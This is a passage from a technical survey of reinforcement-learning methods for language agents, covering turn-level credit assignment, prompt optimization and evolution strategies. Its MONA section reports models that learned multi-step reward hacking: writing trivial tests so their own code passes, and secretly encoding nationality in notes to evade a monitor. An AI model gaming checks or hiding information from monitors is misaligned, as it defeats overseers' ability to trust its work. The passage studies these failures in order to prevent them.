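Discounting can make treating tokens as actions differ from treating turns as actions. If a trainer applies a discount factor of 0.95 once per turn, a reward one turn later keeps 95 per cent of its value. If it applies the factor once per token, a reward that follows a 20-token command keeps only 36 per cent, and the agent learns to prefer commands with fewer tokens. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (2024) presents POAD, a method that avoids this. Within an action, POAD sets the value of a token to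 the value of the best continuation, with no discount. It applies the discount and the environment's reward only at the action's last token. This makes learning token values equivalent to learning the value of whole actions, which is not true of the naive token-by-token version.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization* reports that, across 2,048 rollouts from one search agent's training run, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 per cent of the variance in the critic's predictions within a rollout. Its method, MPO, therefore computes generalized advantage estimates over turns, so the parameter λ shrinks credit once per turn instead of once per token. With λ at 0.95 and a nearly flat critic, the first of the three turns above keeps 90 per cent of its credit for the final reward.

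MPO then adjusts the tokens around the turn's advantage:

$$A_{t,i}=A_t^{\text{turn}}+\beta\big(A_{t,i}^{\text{local}}-\overline{A}_t^{\text{local}}\big)$$

The local term is a token-level estimate that stops at the end of the turn, and the bar denotes its mean over the turn. If a turn has an advantage of 0.3 and its three tokens have local estimates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0, then with β = 1 the tokens get advantages of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, which still average 0.3.

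MPO's update uses one importance ratio for the whole turn. If every token's advantage multiplied the same differentiable ratio, only the sum of the advantages would matter and the local adjustments would cancel. To avoid this, MPO weights each token's term by the value of the turn's ratio but passes gradients only through that token's own probability.

The theoretical argument for the turn ratio compares two lower bounds on how much an update improves the policy. With ten turns of at most 500 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a limit of Δ on each turn's KL divergence, the turn-level bound subtracts up to 90Δ. The token-level bound subtracts a further 4,990Δ, so it can guarantee an improvement only if Δ is below about 0.0002. Both bounds describe worst cases, so a looser bound does not necessarily mean worse training. MPO outperformed the baselines on search, tool-use and automation tasks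 with models of 4 and 30 billion parameters, but it changes both the credit assignment and the ratio, so the gain can't be attributed to the ratio alone. Changes in the critic's estimates between turns also need careful interpretation, because they reflect new information in the tool's reply as well as the quality of the agent's action.

### Updating the last turn first

An agent's early turns are hard to judge while its later turns are poor. Suppose the search agent has not yet learned to read pages and answers correctly only 30 per cent of the time after finding a useful page. Searching is then worth 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.27, less than the 0.40 for answering at once, so training discourages the search. If training first improves the last turn, raising accuracy after a useful page to 90 per cent, searching is worth 0.69 and training encourages it.

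SeeUPO, the method of Hu and colleagues, treats each turn as a separate decision-maker and updates the turns from last to first. At each step it reweights the rollout's advantage by how much the later turns have already changed. It computes the importance ratio over a whole turn.

Their theorem says that this process converges to the best possible policy, under strong conditions:

- The reward is bounded, and the advantage estimates are accurate.
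- Each update finds the best policy within an allowed distance of the old one.
- Each turn has its own policy, so improving the first turn does not alter the last.
- The final reward depends only on the task and the model's own turns, with no state transitions in between.

The last condition rules out random replies, which most tools and all users produce. The third condition does not hold in practice because all turns share one network. Hu and colleagues argue that a large network can behave differently enough from turn to turn, but they do not prove that this is sufficient.

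They also say that existing methods without a critic lack such a guarantee over several turns. GRPO uses the prompt's average reward as the baseline at every turn, so in the example the baseline after a useful page is too low by 0.90 − 0.545 = 0.355. This error cancels on average with fresh samples, but not once clipping applies. The objection is weaker for RLOO, which does not clip. Hu and colleagues find that its gradient is unbiased without discounting, and most language-model training does not discount.

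The table gives average success over four attempts for a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and on BFCL v4, which tests function calls.

| Method | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| GSPO | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| SeeUPO, last turn first | 63.6 | 58.0 |
| SeeUPO, first turn first | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| SeeUPO, random order | 33.3 | 51.3 |
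| SeeUPO, advantages not normalized | 39.9 | 54.3 |
| SeeUPO, normalized within each group | 62.4 | 58.2 |

The update order matters, but updating the first turn first already beats every baseline, so most of the gain does not depend on the theorem. The normalization results support this. Normalizing within each group breaks the theorem's guarantee but barely lowers performance, while leaving the advantages unnormalized lowers the AppWorld score by 24 points even though the guarantee still holds. SeeUPO normalizes over the whole batch by default, which satisfies the theory and works well. Its training steps took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO's.

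### Several commands in one turn

An agent usually issues one command and waits for the result, but it could issue several at once for a routine sequence, such as walking to a cupboard, opening it and taking a cup. In *Act More, Decide Less* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a chunk of up to K commands, and a program runs them in order until the chunk ends or a command is invalid. The whole chunk can count as a single action because the model writes it before seeing any of the results. The problem is then a semi-Markov decision process, as it is with macro actions inside a response.

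Under ordinary GRPO, the model did not learn to use this freedom. It either fell back to one command per turn or produced long chunks that failed because it chose the later commands before seeing the results of the earlier ones. Yang, Jin and colleagues blame the single reward at the end, which they say gives no information about where a chunk should stop. That slightly overstates the problem, since a chunk that runs on too long does lower the reward, but one number per rollout makes it very hard to tell which boundary was at fault.

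Their method, SPACE, uses a language model to divide successful rollouts into reusable routines written as code, and the end of each routine marks the end of a chunk. The agent trains partly on its own chunks and partly on rollouts that call these routines, which the trainer rewrites as plain chunks. After training, the agent no longer needs the library of routines. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, SPACE raised success by 7.0 to 31.3 per cent over the strongest baseline and reduced the number of model turns by 7.4 to 78.9 per cent. These results support teaching chunk boundaries from examples, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can find the boundaries by itself.

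### Actions that edit the context

Long tasks fill the context with old search results, and some agents can now delete them. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, add an operation called Prune&Write to an agent's ordinary tools. The model names the earlier records to remove and writes a note to keep. If H_t is the current list of records, I the set of records to remove and c the note, the next state is

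$$H_{t+1}=\{z\in H_t:\ \mathrm{id}(z)\notin I\}\ \oplus\ \big((I,c),\,\text{status}\big)$$

where ⊕ appends the edit and the system's confirmation. After such an action, the state is no longer the history of everything the model wrote and read.

When an agent deletes earlier turns from its context, the usual training shortcut of feeding in the full transcript once and reading off the probability of every token no longer works. If the agent deleted its third turn before writing its sixth, the transcript gives the sixth turn a prefix that the model did not have when it wrote that turn. Hiding the deleted text from tokens written after the deletion does not fix this, because the model computes its internal representations of the fourth and fifth turns with the third still present, and they retain information from it.

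The remedy is to cut the rollout at each edit. K edits give K + 1 segments, and each begins with the context as it stood after the edit. Every segment gets the whole rollout's advantage, computed as in GRPO. The reward is 1 for success and −0.1 for exceeding 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps.

The model needed examples first, because even OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ignored the operation, repeated it or lost track after an edit. After supervised training and reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-parameter model answered 59.1 per cent of the parts of multi-part questions correctly. It matched a 235-billion-parameter model that kept everything in its context, while using about half as much context on average. The training questions had at most three parts, and the test questions had up to eight.

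*Memory as Action* calls the edited context the state of an MDP, but this holds only if nothing outside the context affects later transitions or rewards. If an agent sends an email and then deletes its record of doing so, the email is still sent but the agent may no longer know about it. A bad deletion may therefore do harm many turns later.

An edit to the context counts as the agent's action only if the policy being trained samples it. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model keeps notes and decides at fixed intervals whether to insert a reminder into the acting model's context. For the acting model, the reminder is part of the environment, like a tool's output, so the trainer should mask its tokens from the loss.

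### How far back reward should reach

In every method so far, an early turn gets credit for what later turns achieve. The agent learns to plan, but it also learns to use early turns to make later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when it requires at least two steps together. They stop credit at the boundary between steps. A step ends with a reward or with a reply that the policy could take into account.

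MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps the immediate reward, drops the expected value of everything after it and adds an overseer's judgement:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big)$$

r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer may look far ahead, but must not base the approval on what actually happened next.

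One of the test environments has a language model first write tests for a programming problem and then write code. The tests earn a reward if they are valid and correct, and the code earns a reward for passing them. With invented numbers, the incentives for the first step look like this:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the code | Ordinary return | Approval | MONA reward for the first step |
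|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the code's reward easy to get. Under MONA, the code's reward never reaches the first step, in which the model writes the tests. If the trainer counted writing the tests and writing the code as one action, or copied the total reward to every token of the rollout as GRPO does, the incentive to write trivial tests would return. MONA's protection therefore depends on where the trainer divides one action from the next.

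Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Over ten runs, the model given ordinary training earned a high measured reward by writing correct tests that all had the same output, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In a second environment, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of nationality. The model learned to encode nationality secretly under ordinary training but not under MONA. In the third environment, a small grid world, MONA also prevented an agent from blocking a camera and then collecting the same reward twice. All three environments were built to allow such hacks, and the two with language models had only two steps, so they test the mechanism but not how often it would matter in ordinary training.

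MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step, such as flattering a user in one reply or misleading the overseer about an action's prospects. Multi-step hacks can also return if the overseer's approval depends on observed outcomes. Even where MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, a model may still plan them if it learned to do so elsewhere.

MONA's main drawback is lower performance. An agent trained this way learns only long-term strategies whose value the overseer can recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder. An overseer would have withheld approval, and the agent would not have learned the move. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They presented it as preparation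 for training AI with strongly superhuman abilities.

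## Prompts as actions

When a model learns to answer questions, the prompt is its state. When developers instead train a program to write prompts for another model, the prompt is the action, and the environment includes the model that answers it, the questions and the scorer. This approach suits models that developers can query but not retrain, such as commercial ones.

Let c be whatever the prompt writer sees, π_φ the writer with weights φ, and M the answering model. The writer samples a prompt p, M samples an answer y to a question x, and the scorer returns R(x, y). The policy gradient is

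$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(p\mid c)\big]$$

As with any environment, the trainer needs only samples of M's behaviour, here its answers, and not its weights or token probabilities.

Suppose the writer chooses with equal probability between two prompts, "Answer directly" and "Work step by step". M answers correctly 20 per cent of the time after the direct prompt and 50 per cent of the time after the stepwise one. The expected reward is 0.35, so the stepwise prompt has an advantage of +0.15 and the direct prompt −0.15. For the log-odds of the stepwise prompt, the average gradient is

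$$0.5(0.15)(0.5)+0.5(-0.15)(-0.5)=0.075$$

Training moves probability to the stepwise prompt, and the expected reward rises towards 0.50. It cannot rise further with these two prompts, because M's weights never change.

M's answers vary randomly, which makes the reward noisy. If M answers correctly after the direct prompt, the reward minus the baseline is +0.65, and that sample favours the worse prompt. Scoring each prompt on several questions reduces the noise, but with ten questions the direct prompt still scores at least as well as the stepwise one about 11 per cent of the time.

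### A prompt writer for one task

Early systems used small networks to generate prompts. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy network to produce prompts for text classification and for rewriting text in another style. The action was the prompt, the environment was the language model with the task's examples, and the reward measured how well the model did the task. The learned prompts beat a range of fine-tuning and prompting methods, although many of the prompts were ungrammatical gibberish.

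*TEMPERA* (2022) makes each edit to a prompt an action. The state is what the frozen language model produces from the current prompt and a batch of examples. The policy picks an edit, which changes the prompt and so the state, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds before a PPO update. The reward depends on how well the language model performs with the edited prompt. Prompt editing is therefore a multi-step MDP in which the language model helps determine both the states and the reward. The edits can depend on the query, so the policy can adapt a prompt to each new query without further training.

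If a language model writes the prompt, the action can again be either a single token or the whole response, which here is the prompt. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) treats each token of the rewritten prompt as an action and trains the prompt-writing model with PPO. The importance ratios and clipping then work as they do for ordinary responses, and the image generator affects training only through the score.

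*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The prompt-writing model receives ten questions, gpt-oss-20b's responses, and whether each response was correct. It then writes one prompt to use for every question in the task. Its reward is gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt, or −0.1 if the prompt has the wrong format. Training used GRPO with eight prompts per group.

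Many questions gave no signal because the answering model always got them right, or always got them wrong, whatever the prompt. Singhal and colleagues removed these questions, which cut the training data by up to half on some benchmarks. Their run had 12,800 rollouts, each a prompt scored on ten questions, so it needed roughly 128,000 answers. Rollout counts are therefore comparable between papers only if they refer to the same unit.

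Training increased the writer's gain over a plain baseline prompt from 5.5 to 16.8 points on Enigmata (puzzles), from 4.4 to 12.2 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multi-step reasoning), and from 17.1 to 41.4 on PlanBench (stacking blocks). On the first two benchmarks, the trained writer's prompts also beat those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two much larger models without this training. On PlanBench, Claude Opus 5's prompts led to higher accuracy than the trained writer's, 58.1 per cent compared with 46.6.

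### Advice for each input

A single prompt has to suit every question. Suppose half the questions in the earlier example ask for facts and half need calculation, with these success rates:

| Prompt | Facts | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Work step by step | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Better prompt for each question | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A writer that sees the question can reach 0.6, while one that must pick a single prompt stops at 0.5.

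*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model, the advisor, to write advice for each input to a larger frozen model. The state is the input, the action is the advice, and the policy is the advisor. The environment adds the advice to the larger model's context, collects the model's answer and scores that answer. In the training code, the call to the larger model happens inside the environment's step. GRPO then updates only the advisor.

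The state can include more than the input. For tax calculations, the larger model attempts an answer, the advisor comments on it, and the larger model revises it. For software tasks, the advisor writes new advice after every five steps the coding agent takes. Each piece of advice is then a turn, and the agent's steps and their results are the reply.

| Task and answering model | Alone | With untrained advisor | With trained advisor |
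|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini (accuracy) | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Translation from Kalamang, GPT-4o mini (overlap with reference) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash (share solved) | 61.2 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash (average steps) | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

Untrained advice made results worse in two of the three tasks, so the gains came from training the advisor and not just from adding a second model. The test sets were small, with 25 tax problems, 50 translations and 49 software issues.

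Training the answering model directly works better when its weights are available. On Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, direct reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31.2 to 42.4. A 3-billion-parameter advisor achieved about 70 per cent of that gain, raising the score from 31.2 to 39.0. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, Asawa and colleagues found no significant improvement from using an advisor. They attribute this to the answering model already having the knowledge an advisor could learn.

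### Prompt search from written feedback

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves prompts without training a writer. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Pick a prompt from a pool. The candidates are prompts that score highest on at least one validation question, and those that lead on more questions have a higher chance.
2. Run it on three training questions and collect the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
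3. Give this material to a language model, which proposes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revision on the same three questions. If the score improves, add it to the pool and test it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. If the system being improved has several prompts, GEPA revises them one at a time.

In reinforcement learning terms, the action is the revised prompt, the environment is the frozen system with its questions and scorer, and the reward is the score. The policy is harder to identify because the reflecting language model that writes the revisions has fixed weights. Its proposals still change over time, since the pool determines what it reads. The model and the pool therefore act together as a policy, although no loss contains the log-probability of a prompt.

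The latest version of the paper compares GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, instructions with exact constraints | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
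| PUPA, protecting private information | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five tasks and worse on AIME. The abstract claims that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts, but that figure includes only the 678 rollouts it took to find the best IFBench prompt. GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts over the full searches. This range somewhat understates GEPA's efficiency, because the totals include validation runs for GEPA but not for GRPO.

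GRPO and GEPA received different information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing prompts instead of weights. GRPO received a score for each rollout, while GEPA also received text about what had gone wrong. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's lead was largest, this text listed the documents that the system had failed to find.

The strength of the GRPO runs is also uncertain. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, although a run that trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer left a similar gap. Agrawal and colleagues report 500 training steps, with gradients accumulated for 20 steps before each update. If both figures refer to the same kind of step, each model received only 25 updates.

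### Later tests of GEPA

Replications in 2026 found that the gains depend heavily on the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran the official GEPA code on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 problems from MATH-500, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent for the DeepSeek model and from 82.8 to 90.4 per cent for the Qwen model. On HotpotQA it helped neither model, and for Qwen the search returned the starting prompt. The models in the replication were given all the relevant paragraphs, whereas the original system had to search for them, so this doesn't contradict the original HotpotQA result. The replication did not include a GRPO run.

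Other papers also report searches that gained little:

- In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), about 8,000 evaluations on Qwen3-8B produced no prompt better than the original. The goal was to match people's judgements about when to endorse someone's action.
- *MAGE* (2026) reports that a fixed maths prompt scored 70.0 per cent with no search at all, more than any of the optimizers it tested that learn from written reflection.
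- *p1* (2026) finds that GEPA left two small Qwen3 models close to their starting scores on reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning over prompts did no better with the full training set, but worked when the trainer used only a few selected questions. On IFBench this selection did worse than GEPA.

Trained writers have had mixed results against GEPA. RLPE's writer won on Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard but lost on PlanBench, 46.6 to 50.8. It lost by a wider margin on JustLogic, a logic benchmark it had not trained on, where the best of three trained writers scored 54.4 per cent and GEPA scored 65.5. GEPA had searched for a JustLogic prompt directly, while the writers saw only ten examples at a time.

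Asawa and colleagues compared advisors with GEPA on five tasks, using the same number of reward evaluations, and the advisors did better on all five. Three of these tasks involved learning users' hidden preferences, such as how long a review each person wanted. GEPA barely improved on the baselines, while the advisors came close to the maximum reward. The preferences appeared only through numerical rewards, so GEPA may have lacked the written feedback it depends on.

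### Is prompt search reinforcement learning?

Black-box optimization means improving the input to a function by measuring its output, without a formula or derivative for the function. GEPA is an example in which the input is a prompt, the output is a noisy score, and the search uses past results to choose what to try next. Training a prompt writer also solves a black-box problem, since it doesn't need M's gradients, but it does so by changing a policy's weights.

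*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, presents its method as a new kind of reinforcement learning. A frozen model samples five answers to each question, with a library of written lessons in its context. When some answers succeed and others fail, the same model summarizes them, writes down why, and then adds, deletes or changes lessons in the library. The written comparison replaces GRPO's numerical advantage.

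In the paper's notation, the policy is π_θ(o|q, E), where q is the question, E the library and o the answer. The action is therefore the answer, and the frozen model is part of the policy. Editing the library corresponds to updating the weights. One could instead treat the edit as the action and the model as part of the environment, as with GEPA, but the paper's algorithm does not score an edit before keeping it.

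| Method | What learning changes | Log-probability in the loss | What runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | The writer's weights | The prompt's | The answering model with one prompt |
| Advisor models | The advisor's weights | The advice's | Both models, on every input |
| GEPA | The pool of prompts | None | The system with its best prompts |
| Training-Free GRPO | The library of lessons | None | The model with the final library |

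The last two methods are best described as black-box optimization. They have no policy gradient, so policy-gradient results about baselines and importance ratios don't apply to them. A search also produces only the text it found, whereas a trained writer can produce a prompt for a new task and an advisor can produce advice for a new input.

Selection error is the main statistical risk in prompt search. If a program tests k prompts on the same n questions and keeps the best, one of them will probably look better than the original by luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the expected apparent gain, when no prompt is really better, as

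$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where σ_Δ is the standard deviation of the score difference between two prompts on one question. For the DeepSeek model on HotpotQA, GEPA tested nine prompts on 100 questions, and σ_Δ was 0.181, so the formula gives 3.8 points. The chosen prompt had gained 1.3 points in validation and lost 0.8 in the final test. The formula treats the prompts as independent, which successive revisions are not, so it is only a rough guide.

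The Youtu-Agent method is a cheap way to improve a strong model slightly, but its results do not show that it can replace weight training for a weak one. With 100 training problems and about $18 of computation, it raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 80.0 to 82.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 67.9 to 73.3 per cent on AIME 2025. Even before it had any written lessons, the DeepSeek model beat the 32-billion-parameter models that the paper compares it with, whose reinforcement learning cost $10,000 or more. Reinforcement learning had raised one of those smaller models from 29.6 to 67.0 per cent on AIME 2024, while the written lessons raised a different 32-billion-parameter model from 29.1 to only 33.5 per cent.

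### Reading a prompt and moving it to another model

A learned prompt is text, so a person can read it, which isn't possible with a change to the weights. For HotpotQA, GEPA turned a one-line instruction into detailed advice on writing the second search query, including a warning against just rephrasing the original question. RLPE's training had no KL penalty to keep the text natural, but its prompts are still readable, probably because of the starting model and the short training run. The gibberish prompts from *RLPrompt* show that a reward for task performance alone does not favour readable text.

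Readable text can still have effects that few readers would predict. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to look for prompts that lower accuracy without contradicting the task. One such prompt added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, to an ordinary instruction about answer format. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model ended its responses by copying the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

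Moving a prompt or a writer to another answering model changes the environment, so the advantages may change too. Prompts that GEPA found with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts found with GPT-4.1 mini itself. The gibberish prompts from *RLPrompt* also kept much of their effect on other models.

RLPE tests whether the prompt-writing model transfers to new models, not whether a fixed prompt does, because the writer sees the new model's answers before writing. Its prompts raised gpt-oss-120b's score on Enigmata by 12.3 points, close to the gain for the smaller model from the same family. For the four models outside that family, the average change ranged from +1.2 to −3.4 points, and three got worse.

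Researchers can also train an advisor with a cheap answering model and then use it with an expensive one. This saves money because even a small training run needs 32,000 calls to the answering model, by Asawa and colleagues' estimate. Their tax advisor raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent. The Kalamang advisor raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, but GPT-5 was already near the human expert's 51.6. With Gemini 3 Pro, the software advisor reduced the average number of steps from 31.7 to 26.3, or 17 per cent. The 24.6 per cent reduction in the abstract is for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

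### Prompts that exploit the scorer

A prompt can raise the score while making the answers worse in ways the scorer does not measure. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) examines requirements already in the starting prompt. The optimizers tended to replace format restrictions with instructions to reason openly, which caused problems when the model's output length was tightly limited. The paper also cites evidence of optimized prompts up to 14.7 times as long as the originals, and a scorer that measures only accuracy does not penalize that length.

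Variety can disappear in the same way. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA improved Qwen3-8B's rating at noughts and crosses, but the number of different games in 200 against a simple opponent fell from 96 to 6. That may be harmless if the developer only cares about winning, but not if they want varied play.

One of RLPE's training prompts forbids the answering model from writing "probably" or "I think" and tells it to assume every problem is solvable. This makes sense when the scorer gives 0 for both wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty, but it would be a bad instruction for an assistant whose users need to know when it is unsure.

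The writer could also exploit RLPE's reward more directly, because RLPE scores each prompt on the same ten questions that the writer has just seen. A prompt that contained the answers would score well but be useless for other questions. The gains on separate test questions suggest that the writer did not mainly do this. Scoring each prompt on ten different questions from the same task would remove the incentive.

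## Weight updates as actions

Prompt search does not change the answering model's weights. For methods that do, "the action is a weight update" can describe very different procedures.

| Method | What the program draws from a trained distribution | What computes the weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-space search | A complete set of weights | An average of the draws, weighted by reward |
| SEAL | Training data or settings, written as text | Supervised fine-tuning on that text |
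| GRPO or PPO | The tokens of a response | A gradient step on scored responses |

### Drawing a complete set of weights

The usual form of parameter-space search is *evolution strategies* (ES). Let θ be the current weights, ε a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight, and σ the size of the changes. The program draws the weights w = θ + σε and keeps them fixed while the model answers a set of questions. The average score is the reward R(w). The action is w, so the policy is a normal distribution over weights, centred on θ. As in prompt search, the model that writes the answers is part of the environment, even though here the action sets its weights.

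REINFORCE needs the gradient of the action's log-probability. For this normal distribution it is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p(w)=\nabla_\theta\Big[-\frac{\lVert w-\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]=\frac{w-\theta}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

so the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

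Suppose a model has a single weight and σ is 0.1. The program tries ε = +1 and gets a reward of 0.34, then tries ε = −1 and gets 0.28. The two estimates are 0.34/0.1 = 3.4 and −0.28/0.1 = −2.8, and their average is 0.3, which is the slope between the two points, 0.06/0.2. Pairing opposite changes cancels the reward they share, much as a baseline does.

The formula contains no token probabilities, so ES needs no backpropagation and does not have to divide credit among tokens. It must instead divide credit among the weights, with one score for billions of simultaneous random changes.

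Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Choose 30 random seeds, each of which regenerates one full set of noise. Storing seeds instead of noise saves memory.
2. For each seed, add the noise to the weights layer by layer, let the model answer the training questions, and subtract the noise again.
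3. Normalize the 30 rewards by their mean and standard deviation, as GRPO does within a group, to get Z₁ to Z₃₀.
4. Move θ by (α/30) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where the learning rate α absorbs the factor 1/σ.

The models use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so all the randomness comes from the weights. This changes the objective. In the toy model, with the log-odds as the weights and σ = 0.1, the log-odds of a as the first token are 0.41, so a draw changes that token only if it is more than four standard deviations below the mean. Almost every draw begins with a, so the search gets almost no information about the first token. After a, the two tokens are tied, so half the draws answer "ab" and half answer "aa". The gradient for the log-odds of b after a is then 0.40/0.1 = 4.0, compared with 0.15 when the model samples its tokens. A real reward averages over many questions, so a perturbation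 is likely to change at least some close choices.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) states the objective of evolution strategies (ES) as the expected reward under Gaussian changes to the weights. ES therefore favours weights whose neighbours also earn high rewards. Developers deploy θ, the centre of the distribution, rather than one of the sampled sets of weights that earned the rewards.

### What theory predicts

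*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) examines when randomly changing the weights should work better than randomly changing the actions. It first considers a one-step problem in which a linear model with b input features predicts one number. Exploring the weights takes on the order of b²/ϵ⁴ rounds to reduce average regret to ϵ, while exploring the action takes on the order of 1/ϵ⁴, regardless of b. Exploring the action takes fewer rounds because the learner already knows how its weights affect its output and only has to find out which outputs score well.

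Long tasks reduce this advantage. To bring the squared gradient below ϵ, the bounds are

$$\text{weights: }O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\epsilon^3}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{actions: }O\!\left(\frac{p^2H^4}{\epsilon^4}\right)$$

where d is the number of weights, p the number of coordinates in an action and H the number of steps. In experiments on simulated control tasks, exploring the weights overtook exploring the actions as H grew.

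For language models, the comparison depends on what counts as the action. Ignoring constants, the two bounds are equal at ϵ = p²H⁴/d². With 7 billion weights (d), 1,000 tokens (H) and p = 1, ϵ is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so exploring actions has the better bound unless the required precision is extreme. If p is instead the size of a 128,000-token vocabulary, ϵ is about 330, and exploring weights has the better bound at almost any useful precision. The theory doesn't determine which value of p is right, because it assumes continuous actions such as the torques on a robot's joints. The bounds are also only upper limits on the samples needed, so they gave researchers a reason to doubt that ES would scale but didn't prove that it wouldn't.

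### Results on Countdown

Qiu and colleagues tested ES mainly on Countdown, in which a model uses basic arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target. Across seven Qwen and Llama models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO with groups of 30. All methods had the same number of training evaluations. ES used the same settings throughout, whereas PPO and GRPO were each tuned with a small search over learning rates and KL penalties.

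Two later studies repeated the comparison. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same ES implementation but a different GRPO library. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer model and turned off GRPO's KL penalty. The table gives Countdown accuracy in per cent. For Qiu and colleagues' GRPO runs, it gives the better result from two group sizes.

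| Model | Study | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qiu and colleagues | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hoy and colleagues | 74.5 | 75.1 after 100 iterations, 78.6 after 300 |

For the two small models, GRPO scores differ much more between the studies than ES scores do. Much of ES's original lead therefore probably came from weak GRPO runs, although the evaluation protocols may also differ. On three other maths benchmarks, Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in five of six comparisons, by up to about 4 points. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap on GSM8K, where plain ES averaged 72.07 over five models and GRPO 73.26. Their version of ES, which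 reweights questions by difficulty and replays some of them, reached 73.53. ES can evidently compete with GRPO on such tasks, but the evidence that it is generally better is weak.

### Why 30 draws can be enough

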